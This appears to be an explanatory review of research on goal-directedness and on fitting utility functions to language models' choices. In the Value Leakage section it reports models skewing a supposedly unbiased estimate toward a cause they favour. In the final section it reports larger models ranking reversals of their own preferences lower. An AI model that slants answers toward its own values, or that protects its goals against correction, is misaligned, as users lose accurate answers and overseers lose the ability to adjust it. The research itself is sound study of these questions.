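A thermostat that always switches on the heating when the room is cold would get a high score on this measure, since a goal predicts its behaviour much better than chance. But the rule "if the room is cold, switch on the heating" also predicts its behaviour much better than chance. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare these two kinds of explanation. Describing a system as a device means specifying what it does in response to each input, while describing it as an agent means specifying a goal and assuming that it usually takes the best action for that goal. They start by treating the two descriptions as equally likely, then use Bayes' rule to update on what the system does.

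They apply this to a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. When modelled as an agent, the triangle has the goal of reaching one of the balloons and makes mistakes at some unknown rate. When it is modelled as a device, each move depends on its last move and what is in front of it, which allows more than 10¹⁴ different sets of rules.

Suppose the triangle is already moving right and takes ten more steps to the right through empty squares. Each step is the single best move towards the red balloon, and the other balloons are elsewhere. If the triangle is an agent, the probability of this path is about 1/4 × 1/11 = 0.023, where 1/4 is the chance that it wants the red balloon and 1/11 allows for every possible error rate. If it is a device, the probability is 6/(11 × 12 × 13) = 0.0035, because it could have done many other things on empty squares. The triangle is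 therefore about 87% likely to be an agent. If it instead kept circling the edge of the room, the device description would soon become more likely, because a few rules about turning at walls would explain its path better than a goal of reaching any balloon.

A goal can also be the better description of a system that only reacts to its inputs. Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network in AlphaGo, the Go program that beat champions. The network plays well even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. A mechanical description is better for a falling stone, because Newton's laws already predict its parabolic path, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves that path unexplained.

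Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer's prior knowledge and on how easily the observer can use each kind of explanation. They also allow an agent to change its goal, as people often do. If such changes are rare, a goal is still the better explanation, so a system can count as an agent over a period even if no single utility function represents it throughout.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look for signs that a policy serves some goal without having to propose which goal. They measure how much more likely we are to get the policy by picking a reward function at random and finding a nearly optimal policy for it than by picking a policy at random. In small artificial environments, policies that scored higher tended to keep more states within reach and to spend less time standing still.

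### Systems that return to their target

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) describes steering without using a utility function. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target states, and keeps doing so if disturbed. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom even if we push it partway up the side. A program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess will still find it if we overwrite the guess while the program is running. A satellite is not an optimizing system, because if we nudge it, it stays in its new orbit.

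Flint's definition applies to the whole system, so we don't have to divide it into an agent and its surroundings. For example, a tree tends to grow to its full size even if we cut off a branch, but no part of the tree optimizes the rest.

Flint measures the strength of steering by the range of disturbances a system can overcome. A barrier across the valley will stop the ball, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over. Yudkowsky's measure instead depends on how unlikely the final state is. Daniel Filan pointed out that a bottle cap keeps water inside a bottle, which is a tiny part of the space the water could occupy, so some definitions of optimization would count the cap as an optimizer. Flint's definition doesn't, because water that gets out has no tendency to go back in.

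Flint also considers how easily we can change a system's target. We could make the robot take the ball somewhere else by altering a few cells in its memory. Without the robot, we could change nothing in the ball to give it another destination, so we would have to reshape the valley. A tree is in between, since we could change the shape of its leaves only by altering the DNA in all of its cells. Changing the robot's destination doesn't make it any worse at moving balls, so the direction of its steering is separate from the strength. We can naturally describe the robot as having a goal that we could write down as a utility function.

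A set of target states doesn't specify how a system would choose between gambles. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested that only agents, which choose between actions with uncertain results, need a utility function, and that a ranking of states is enough for other optimizing processes.

### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measure like the one from MacDermott and colleagues only shows how well a formal model fits the system.

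Some of their examples concern goals that the agent can't affect. If there is no cheese in the grid, every way of moving is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so we can't tell a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering about. MacDermott and colleagues give both mice a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest possible score in this grid, so the result doesn't show that the mice lack the goal. They are right, but MacDermott and colleagues also say that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't always mean there is no goal.

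It is also unclear how precisely to specify a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any piece of cheese, or just to stop being hungry. These goals lead to the same behaviour in the original grid, so they get the same score. We can separate some of them by changing the grid, as with the robot and its charger, but some finer distinctions will always remain untested.

Rajcic and Søgaard's third difficulty arises when there are several agents. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large as the number of possible decisions grows. We could record how one mouse behaves and treat that behavior as part of the other's environment, but our score would then hold only while the first mouse kept behaving that way.

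The main reply is that the measure is explicitly relative to a candidate goal. MacDermott and colleagues define how goal-directed a mouse is only with respect to a given utility function and a given model of its situation. Two observers who agree on both will calculate the same number, so the score is objective in the same way as a train's speed relative to the ground.

However, observers may have good reasons to choose different models. Suppose the mouse can't see the cheese and always follows its sense of smell, which leads it to the cheese 80% of the time. An observer who models it as responding to the cheese's true position will give it a score of 0.19, while one who models it as responding to the smell will give it the maximum of 0.69, because it always makes the best choice given what it knows. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a proposal by Tom Everitt and colleagues to measure an agent's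 abilities separately and then compare its behaviour with the best that those abilities allow. This would show that the mouse has a poor sense of smell rather than a weak desire for cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that we can't attach a single number to an agent without first deciding how to describe its situation and its possible goals. But their argument doesn't show that these decisions are arbitrary, since some descriptions predict new behaviour much better than others.

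### Structure that utilities leave out

Even if a utility function predicts an agent perfectly, we may not know what form the agent's goal takes. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare goals to sentences. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" have the same meaning but different structures. They suggest that the meaning of a goal is the preferences it expresses, which agents can represent in different ways. A single reward or utility, such as 7, has no meaning by itself.

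The form matters because people combine goals. Someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury can form the goal of running it without getting injured. We can't get the right behaviour by combining the best behaviour for each goal. In Abel and Ho's example, a rat wants a large cheese straight ahead and a small blue cheese on one side, so it curves towards the blue one on its way. Another time it wants the large cheese and a small pink one on the other side, and curves that way. If we average the two routes, the rat goes straight ahead and misses both small cheeses, whereas it collects all three if we combine the goals first.

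Two goals with nearly the same meaning can also differ in how useful they are. Abel and Ho point out that "cook at home more" and "eat out less" recommend roughly the same behaviour, but the first is easier to start planning from, because you can think of one dish to cook instead of many restaurants to avoid. A utility function fitted to someone's meals would not show which goal they had in mind.

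Some ways of writing down a goal also can't express certain preferences. In reinforcement learning, designers usually give an agent a reward that depends only on its current situation and action. Abel and Ho describe a 2021 theorem that, in any finite environment, there is a division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no reward of this kind can express. For example, suppose a driver has to travel along two roads and may keep left or keep right, but must not switch sides. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for driving on the left and right of the first road, and L₂ and R₂ those for the second. Keeping left throughout must be better than switching to the right, so L₁ + L₂ > L₁ + R₂, which means L₂ > R₂. But keeping right throughout must be better than switching to the left, so R₁ + R₂ > R₁ + L₂, which means R₂ > L₂ and contradicts the first result.

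A utility function over whole journeys can represent the driver's preferences by giving 1 to any journey that stays on one side of the road and 0 to the rest. These preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so the limitation comes from rewarding each stretch of road separately. If we measured the driver's goal-directedness using only such rewards, we might wrongly conclude that the driver had no consistent goal.

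We can learn something about the form of an agent's goal by changing what the agent knows. Abel and Ho describe a standard experiment in which a rat learns to find water in a maze and researchers then move the water. A rat that soon stops going to the old place was probably pursuing the water, while one that keeps going there has probably formed a habit.

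## Whether utility functions fitted to language models predict what they do

Researchers can restart a language model as often as they like, so they can ask it thousands of questions and then check whether its answers predict what it does in other situations. Since 2025, several groups have fitted utility functions to models and run this kind of check.

### From pairwise choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked a model which of two states of the world it would prefer, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the options in both orders, because a model's answer can depend on which option comes first. For each pair, they recorded how often the model chose each option. For example, it might choose the parrot 84% of the time.

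They then assumed that the utility of each outcome varies from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and that the model chooses whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability that it chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. If the means are 1 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.18, the fraction is 0.6/0.6 = 1, and Φ(1) is 84%. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match all the answers, and the means serve as the utilities.

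Von Neumann and Morgenstern used gambles to measure the distance between two outcomes, while this method uses how reliably the model chooses one over the other. A good fit therefore shows that the model ranks outcomes consistently, but we need a separate test of whether it maximizes expected utility.

Mazeika and colleagues tested the preferences of 23 models over 500 outcomes. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle of preferences, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose at random between each pair. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately in larger models.

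Larger models also had firmer preferences across different versions of the same question, which the paper treats as a sign of Completeness. But a model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't report a preferential gap. If it picks each option half the time, we can't tell whether it has a gap or is indifferent unless we improve one option slightly and ask again.

In the separate test, the researchers asked models about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and fitted a utility to each lottery as if it were an ordinary outcome. In larger models, this utility was closer to the average utility of the prizes. This also held when models had to judge the probabilities themselves, such as who would win a future election. This is better evidence for expected utility than the lack of cycles in their preferences, which requires only a ranking.

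The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a certain museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Here the models had to do more than choose a letter, but the questions were still about what they would prefer.

No developer would want a model to have some of these preferences. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Hyperbolic discounting closely fitted its choices between $1,000 now and larger sums up to five years later, and it fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Every choice was between an immediate sum and a delayed one, so the experiment couldn't reveal the preference reversals that hyperbolic discounting leads to.

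### Offering models what they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether these preferences would motivate a model to do better work. They used seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and fitted separate utilities for four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and enacting various policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and kind of outcome.

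Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other, from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the pieces written under the two versions without knowing which outcome went with which piece. The researchers ran 8,400 such comparisons, and others in which they changed a different part of the prompt.

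| First version | Second version | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to try hard | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The percentages leave out ties. The first is so close to 50% that it could easily be chance, and the preferred outcome did not reliably improve the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Telling the model to try hard improved the work in 25 of them. This instruction also made essays longer and better argued, while the preferred outcome had no reliable effect on the features that the researchers measured.

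An expected utility maximizer could produce the first result if effort didn't reduce its utility. It would do its best in both versions, because saving lives of any nationality is better than saving none. But the models weren't doing their best, since they did better when told to try hard. They also did no better when 1,000 human lives were at stake than when the prompt mentioned no outcome. If effort did reduce utility, we would expect larger differences in utility between outcomes to produce larger differences in quality, but Zhou and Ackerman found no such trend. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference either.

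Another possibility is that the models didn't believe in the sponsor, in which case their utilities could be real and still have no effect on their work. Models wrote worse entries when winning would supposedly fund something harmful, which is evidence against this, but training may have taught them to react badly to any mention of harm, whether they believe it or not. The researchers also didn't test the most capable models available, because of the cost.

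### Advice, refusals and estimates

Preferences predict some kinds of behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured how five leading models ranked 72 possible recipients of donations. They asked each model to compare every pair, and also to rank 36 of the recipients directly. The two rankings had a correlation of at least 0.91 in every model.

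In separate conversations, a user asked which of two recipients to donate to. The models' advice correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. Models also refused to give advice more often when they ranked the recipients low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Nobody had told the models to act on their preferences, but the prompt said the decision was subjective, which the researchers think may have encouraged them to do so.

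The researchers then gave the models reading-comprehension questions and said that correct answers would earn money for one of the recipients. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient. In one of them, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. A third model was slightly less accurate when it preferred the recipient, and two others showed no clear effect. Preferences had no detectable effect on longer tasks that required tools, but this part of the study was too small to detect a modest effect.

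Giving advice about donations is much like stating a preference between the recipients, so a strong correlation is unsurprising. Answering a reading question serves a preference only indirectly, as a means to some outcome, and the effect on those answers was tiny or absent, as in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment. Slama and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training may outweigh models' preferences during a task, or that the preferences may be associations learned from text rather than goals.

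Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found that a model's values can affect its work even when the user wants an unbiased answer. In one test, a user asks for the most accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentions a bet. If the estimate is above a threshold, the user will donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. Another version of the prompt swaps the two causes. Most models gave different estimates in the two versions.

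In one case, a bet would send money to the good cause only if Claude Opus 4.6's estimate was below 40 million. The model first calculated 54 million, then revised its assumptions several times, getting 48 million and 41 million before settling on 36 million. According to the summary of its reasoning, it meant to ignore the bet and answer honestly. Qwen models more often wrote that they were aiming for the good cause.

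The giraffe test may differ from the writing competition because the model's number alone determines where the money goes. A better essay only raises the chance of winning, so the model has to treat good writing as a means to winning. If so, fitted utilities should predict behaviour best when a model's answer directly selects an outcome. One of Betley and colleagues' own results doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because models in an exploratory experiment put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

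Abels and colleagues also tested prediction in the games they used to estimate preferences and planning errors together. They fitted utilities to answers in one-off tasks and used them to predict the final round of each game. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own earnings. Their accuracy about the partner's earnings and the effect on the environment varied between games and models. In these games a choice does select an outcome directly, so directness can't be the only thing that affects how well fitted utilities predict behavior.

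### Choosing a task and then doing it

In the studies so far, models ranked outcomes that would never happen. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, instead had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start work on the one they chose. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. There were three experiments:

- Models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 20 or 40 words.
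- Models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from the website Quora.
- Models chose between two pieces of professional work from GDPval, a set of realistic tasks from 44 occupations.

More capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences between questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the chance of a cycle. Part of this trend comes from weaker models that tend to choose an option because of its position, first or second. Such a model will often produce cycles when the order is random, even if it has no conflicting preferences about the tasks. Without the most biased models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions but only −0.25 for professional work, and the weaker correlation could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues think the full set of models is more representative, since choices that depend on order are inconsistent whatever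 their cause. This is fair for judging whether a utility function describes the choices, but less so for judging whether the model has conflicting goals.

The preferences were often strong and similar across models. Models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. They tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Nearly all of them most liked questions that the researchers designed to draw out the kind of writing models produce when they can choose any topic. Developers have no obvious reason to train a model to avoid tedious work, so Wang and colleagues think many of these preferences emerged without anyone intending them.

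These findings are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's. Wang and colleagues show that models choose consistently when they have to do the task they choose, but they didn't test whether a model would work harder to get a task it likes. The post *do llms have desires* also suggests that when a model reports how much it likes a task, it may be predicting how well it will do. If that applies to choices too, a model might choose a question about a concept over one about relationships because it expects to answer it better. A preference between tasks also concerns the model's own activity, so it is weak evidence of which way the model would steer anything outside the conversation.

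### Weighing mistakes in a diagnosis

To infer preferences from decisions under uncertainty, we also need to know what the model believes. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models information about patients. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had a certain condition and, in a separate conversation, asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They then looked for the penalties for a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral that best explained the model's decisions.

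Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.5 for deferring. If p is the probability of the condition, diagnosing it has an expected penalty of 1 − p and ruling it out has an expected penalty of 4p. The model should therefore diagnose the condition when p is above 50%, rule it out when p is below 12.5%, and defer in between. We can work out the ratios between the penalties from the probabilities at which a model switches between these options.

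The table shows how often each model's decisions were the best ones given its stated probabilities and three different sets of costs.

| Model | Costs the model said it would use | Costs fitted to its decisions | Costs fitted after it was shown its own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
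| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The fitted costs describe the decisions moderately well, and much better than the models' own accounts of their priorities do. But the researchers fitted the costs to these same decisions, so the middle column measures how well the costs describe those decisions, not how well they predict new ones. Some of the agreement is also easy to achieve. Models sometimes deferred in almost every case, and a deferral cost near zero accounts for that.

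The last column is surprising because the researchers gave each model no new information about the patient, only the probability that the same model had already given in the other conversation. The models' decisions became more consistent, but the fitted utilities also changed, and the models acted as though deferring had become worse. A utility function that changes when an agent is told its own belief doesn't represent a fixed set of priorities.

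Yamin and colleagues also told models which costs to use. The fitted costs usually moved in the right direction, but they often fell short or overshot, and sometimes they moved the wrong way. The researchers calculated how much each model would improve if it adopted the new costs exactly, and this had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used the costs fitted after the instruction instead. So the division into beliefs and costs explained most of the instruction's effect, even though the models followed the instruction imperfectly.

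It worked less well for beliefs. The researchers supplied the correct probability and compared the predicted improvements with the actual ones. The correlation was −0.26 if they assumed the costs stayed the same, and 0.75 if they allowed the costs to change. The instruction meant to correct a model's beliefs had also changed its apparent preferences.

### Guessing what someone else would pay

Some software asks a language model to estimate what a user wants, fits a utility function to the answers, and uses it to recommend a flight or a flat. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether any single function could fit such answers. They gave six models a description of a person's preferences, so the study concerns the models' judgments about that person, not the models' own preferences.

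They asked models the most that a person would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change for the person to find two offers equally good. Suppose a model says that someone would pay up to $400 for the first flight and $500 for the second, and that the flights cost $300 and $350. The person would gain $100 from the first and $150 from the second, so the second would have to cost $50 more for the two to be equally good. If the model's average answer to the second question is $20, no single utility in dollars fits both answers.

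The researchers also checked whether direct comparisons agree with indirect ones. If a model prefers the second flight to the first until the second's price rises by $50, and prefers a third to the second until the third's price rises by $30, then it should prefer the third to the first until the third's price rises by $80. The researchers repeated every question many times and compared averages, so that random variation wouldn't count as inconsistency.

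The models' answers about flights, flats and hotels showed large and persistent inconsistencies, especially between the two kinds of question. This matters for software that mixes both kinds of answer. It is weaker evidence that no utility function fits the answers, because the test assumes that an extra dollar always matters equally to the person. The result also doesn't contradict the studies of models' own choices, since a model might rank options consistently but price them inconsistently.

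### Tests that need no right answer

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes testing models with theorems about exactly which patterns of answers a rational agent could give. The first, by Bruno de Finetti, concerns beliefs. If a model gives rain a 40% chance and no rain a 40% chance, someone could buy two bets at 40 cents each, one on rain and one on no rain, that each pay a dollar if they win. They would spend 80 cents and always collect a dollar. The largest guaranteed profit, relative to the total size of the bets, measures how inconsistent the model's beliefs are.

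The second test uses Afriat's theorem. We give the model a budget, vary the prices and see what it buys. Suppose it has $10 each time:

| Prices | It buys | Cost of the other basket at these prices |
|---|---|---|
| Apples $1, loaves $2 | 2 apples and 4 loaves | $8 |
| Apples $2, loaves $1 | 4 apples and 2 loaves | $8 |

Each time, the model could have bought the other basket and had $2 left. If it always wants more of both goods, each choice shows that it prefers the basket it bought to the other one, so no utility function of this kind fits both choices. The contradiction would disappear if we counted a basket as affordable only when it cost less than 80% of the budget, so this model scores 0.8 on a standard index of consistency, where 1 is perfect. According to Andrews, a 2023 study found that GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on average, but the study used only two goods and few budgets, which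 makes contradictions harder to find.

A model could pass both tests and still fail to combine its beliefs with its preferences. A third test, based on a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, checks for this failure. The model buys claims that pay out in different circumstances, and it passes if one set of probabilities and one utility function could explain all its purchases.

Since each theorem gives conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, a model whose answers meet them can't fail any further test of the same kind of rationality on those answers. Developers could also use the scores in training without deciding what the model should want. Andrews stresses that this is also a limitation, because a model with terrible goals can pass every test. He recommends fixing a role for the model, such as a weather forecaster, since it isn't clear that answers given in different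 roles should agree.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, look at the numbers a model computes before it answers. A language model gives each possible next word a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If the answers "A" and "B" have scores u(A) and u(B), and we ignore all other words, then

P(A) = exp(u(A)/τ) / (exp(u(A)/τ) + exp(u(B)/τ)),

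where τ is a setting called temperature. If the scores are 2 and 1, the model chooses A 73% of the time when τ is 1 and 88% of the time when τ is 0.5. Economists use the same formula for a person whose utilities vary randomly, so we can read the scores as utilities.

This is true of any model and any prompt, even a meaningless one, so it has the same problem as the utility functions that fit a twitching robot. The claim is informative only if an option keeps its utility when the rest of the prompt changes. Buchanan and Foster tested this by offering twelve models investments with different average returns and risks. The models ranked the investments almost perfectly transitively and rejected those with both lower average returns and higher risk. But moving an option to another position could change its score, and adding a clearly worse third option could change how strongly a model preferred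 one of the original two. The ranking usually stayed the same, so these effects mattered mainly when two options were almost equally good.

All twelve models avoided risk, but to different degrees, so a customer's portfolio could depend on which company's model they used. The researchers also trained one model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its later choices closely matched that attitude. At least for simple investments, developers can therefore set a model's preferences as well as measure them.

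Forced choices like these may be unusually easy to make consistently. Andrews cites Tak and colleagues, who tested models against von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms in 2026 and found widespread violations, though fewer in models that reasoned for longer.

### Inconsistent errors

Longer reasoning seems to have a different effect on hard tasks. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

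error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". For example, a model might write a program many times, with each version scoring 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails.

| Passes | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Share from variance |
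|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The last row shows that a model can be very reliable and still have a high share, because its few failures are scattered. With a single test, the share equals the pass rate.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance. This is partly because models usually reason longer on harder questions. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, the researchers divided the answers to each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

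The researchers suggest that small deviations add up unless something corrects them. If each step adds an independent error with a variance of 1, the variance after 100 steps is 100, and the model will typically be about 10 units off course. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions over several attempts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, but bias stayed the same. An agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo its actions and try again.

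The effect of size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were equally or slightly less consistent. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these models got larger, bias fell faster than variance. They conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to follow it through many steps. They expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

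However, an agent with a consistent goal can still make inconsistent errors. An archer whose arrows land evenly around the bullseye has no bias, so all her error comes from variance, but she aims at the same point every time. An agent with the right goal can also make consistent errors. A student who always names Sydney as the capital of Australia may want to answer correctly but have a false belief. Splitting error into bias and variance therefore measures how predictable a model's failures are, but identifying the model's goal requires other evidence.

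The tasks in the study also had clear right answers, and the researchers think the models' training rewarded roughly what its designers wanted. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect bias to come to dominate as models improve. The agent that learned to run to the far right in CoinRun, for example, repeatedly failed in the same way. The models in the study date from 2025, so newer ones may be better at correcting themselves during long tasks.

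### Goal drift

An agent's goal might also change during a long task, which researchers call goal drift. We can't detect this by dividing the agent's errors into bias and variance. Errors caused by drift would count as bias if the goal drifted the same way on every attempt at a task, and as variance if it drifted differently each time. A model that got confused could produce either pattern.

A more direct test would be to save copies of a model at several points in a task, ask each copy the same pairwise questions, and fit a utility function to each set of answers. If the goal were drifting, the direction of the fitted utilities would turn further from the original as the task went on. A difference between two contexts wouldn't establish drift, because a model can have different priorities in a game and in a questionnaire without either set changing over time. We would also have to test each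 copy's behaviour, since Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that a model could keep giving the same answers while its behaviour changed, or the reverse.

Mazeika and colleagues also examined how models rank futures in which their own preferences have reversed. The larger the model, the lower it tended to rank reversals of its strongest preferences. We would expect this of an agent like Clippy, which has a reason to protect its goal. But the rankings again came from answers to pairwise questions, and the researchers say the results don't show that current models actively resist attempts to change their values.
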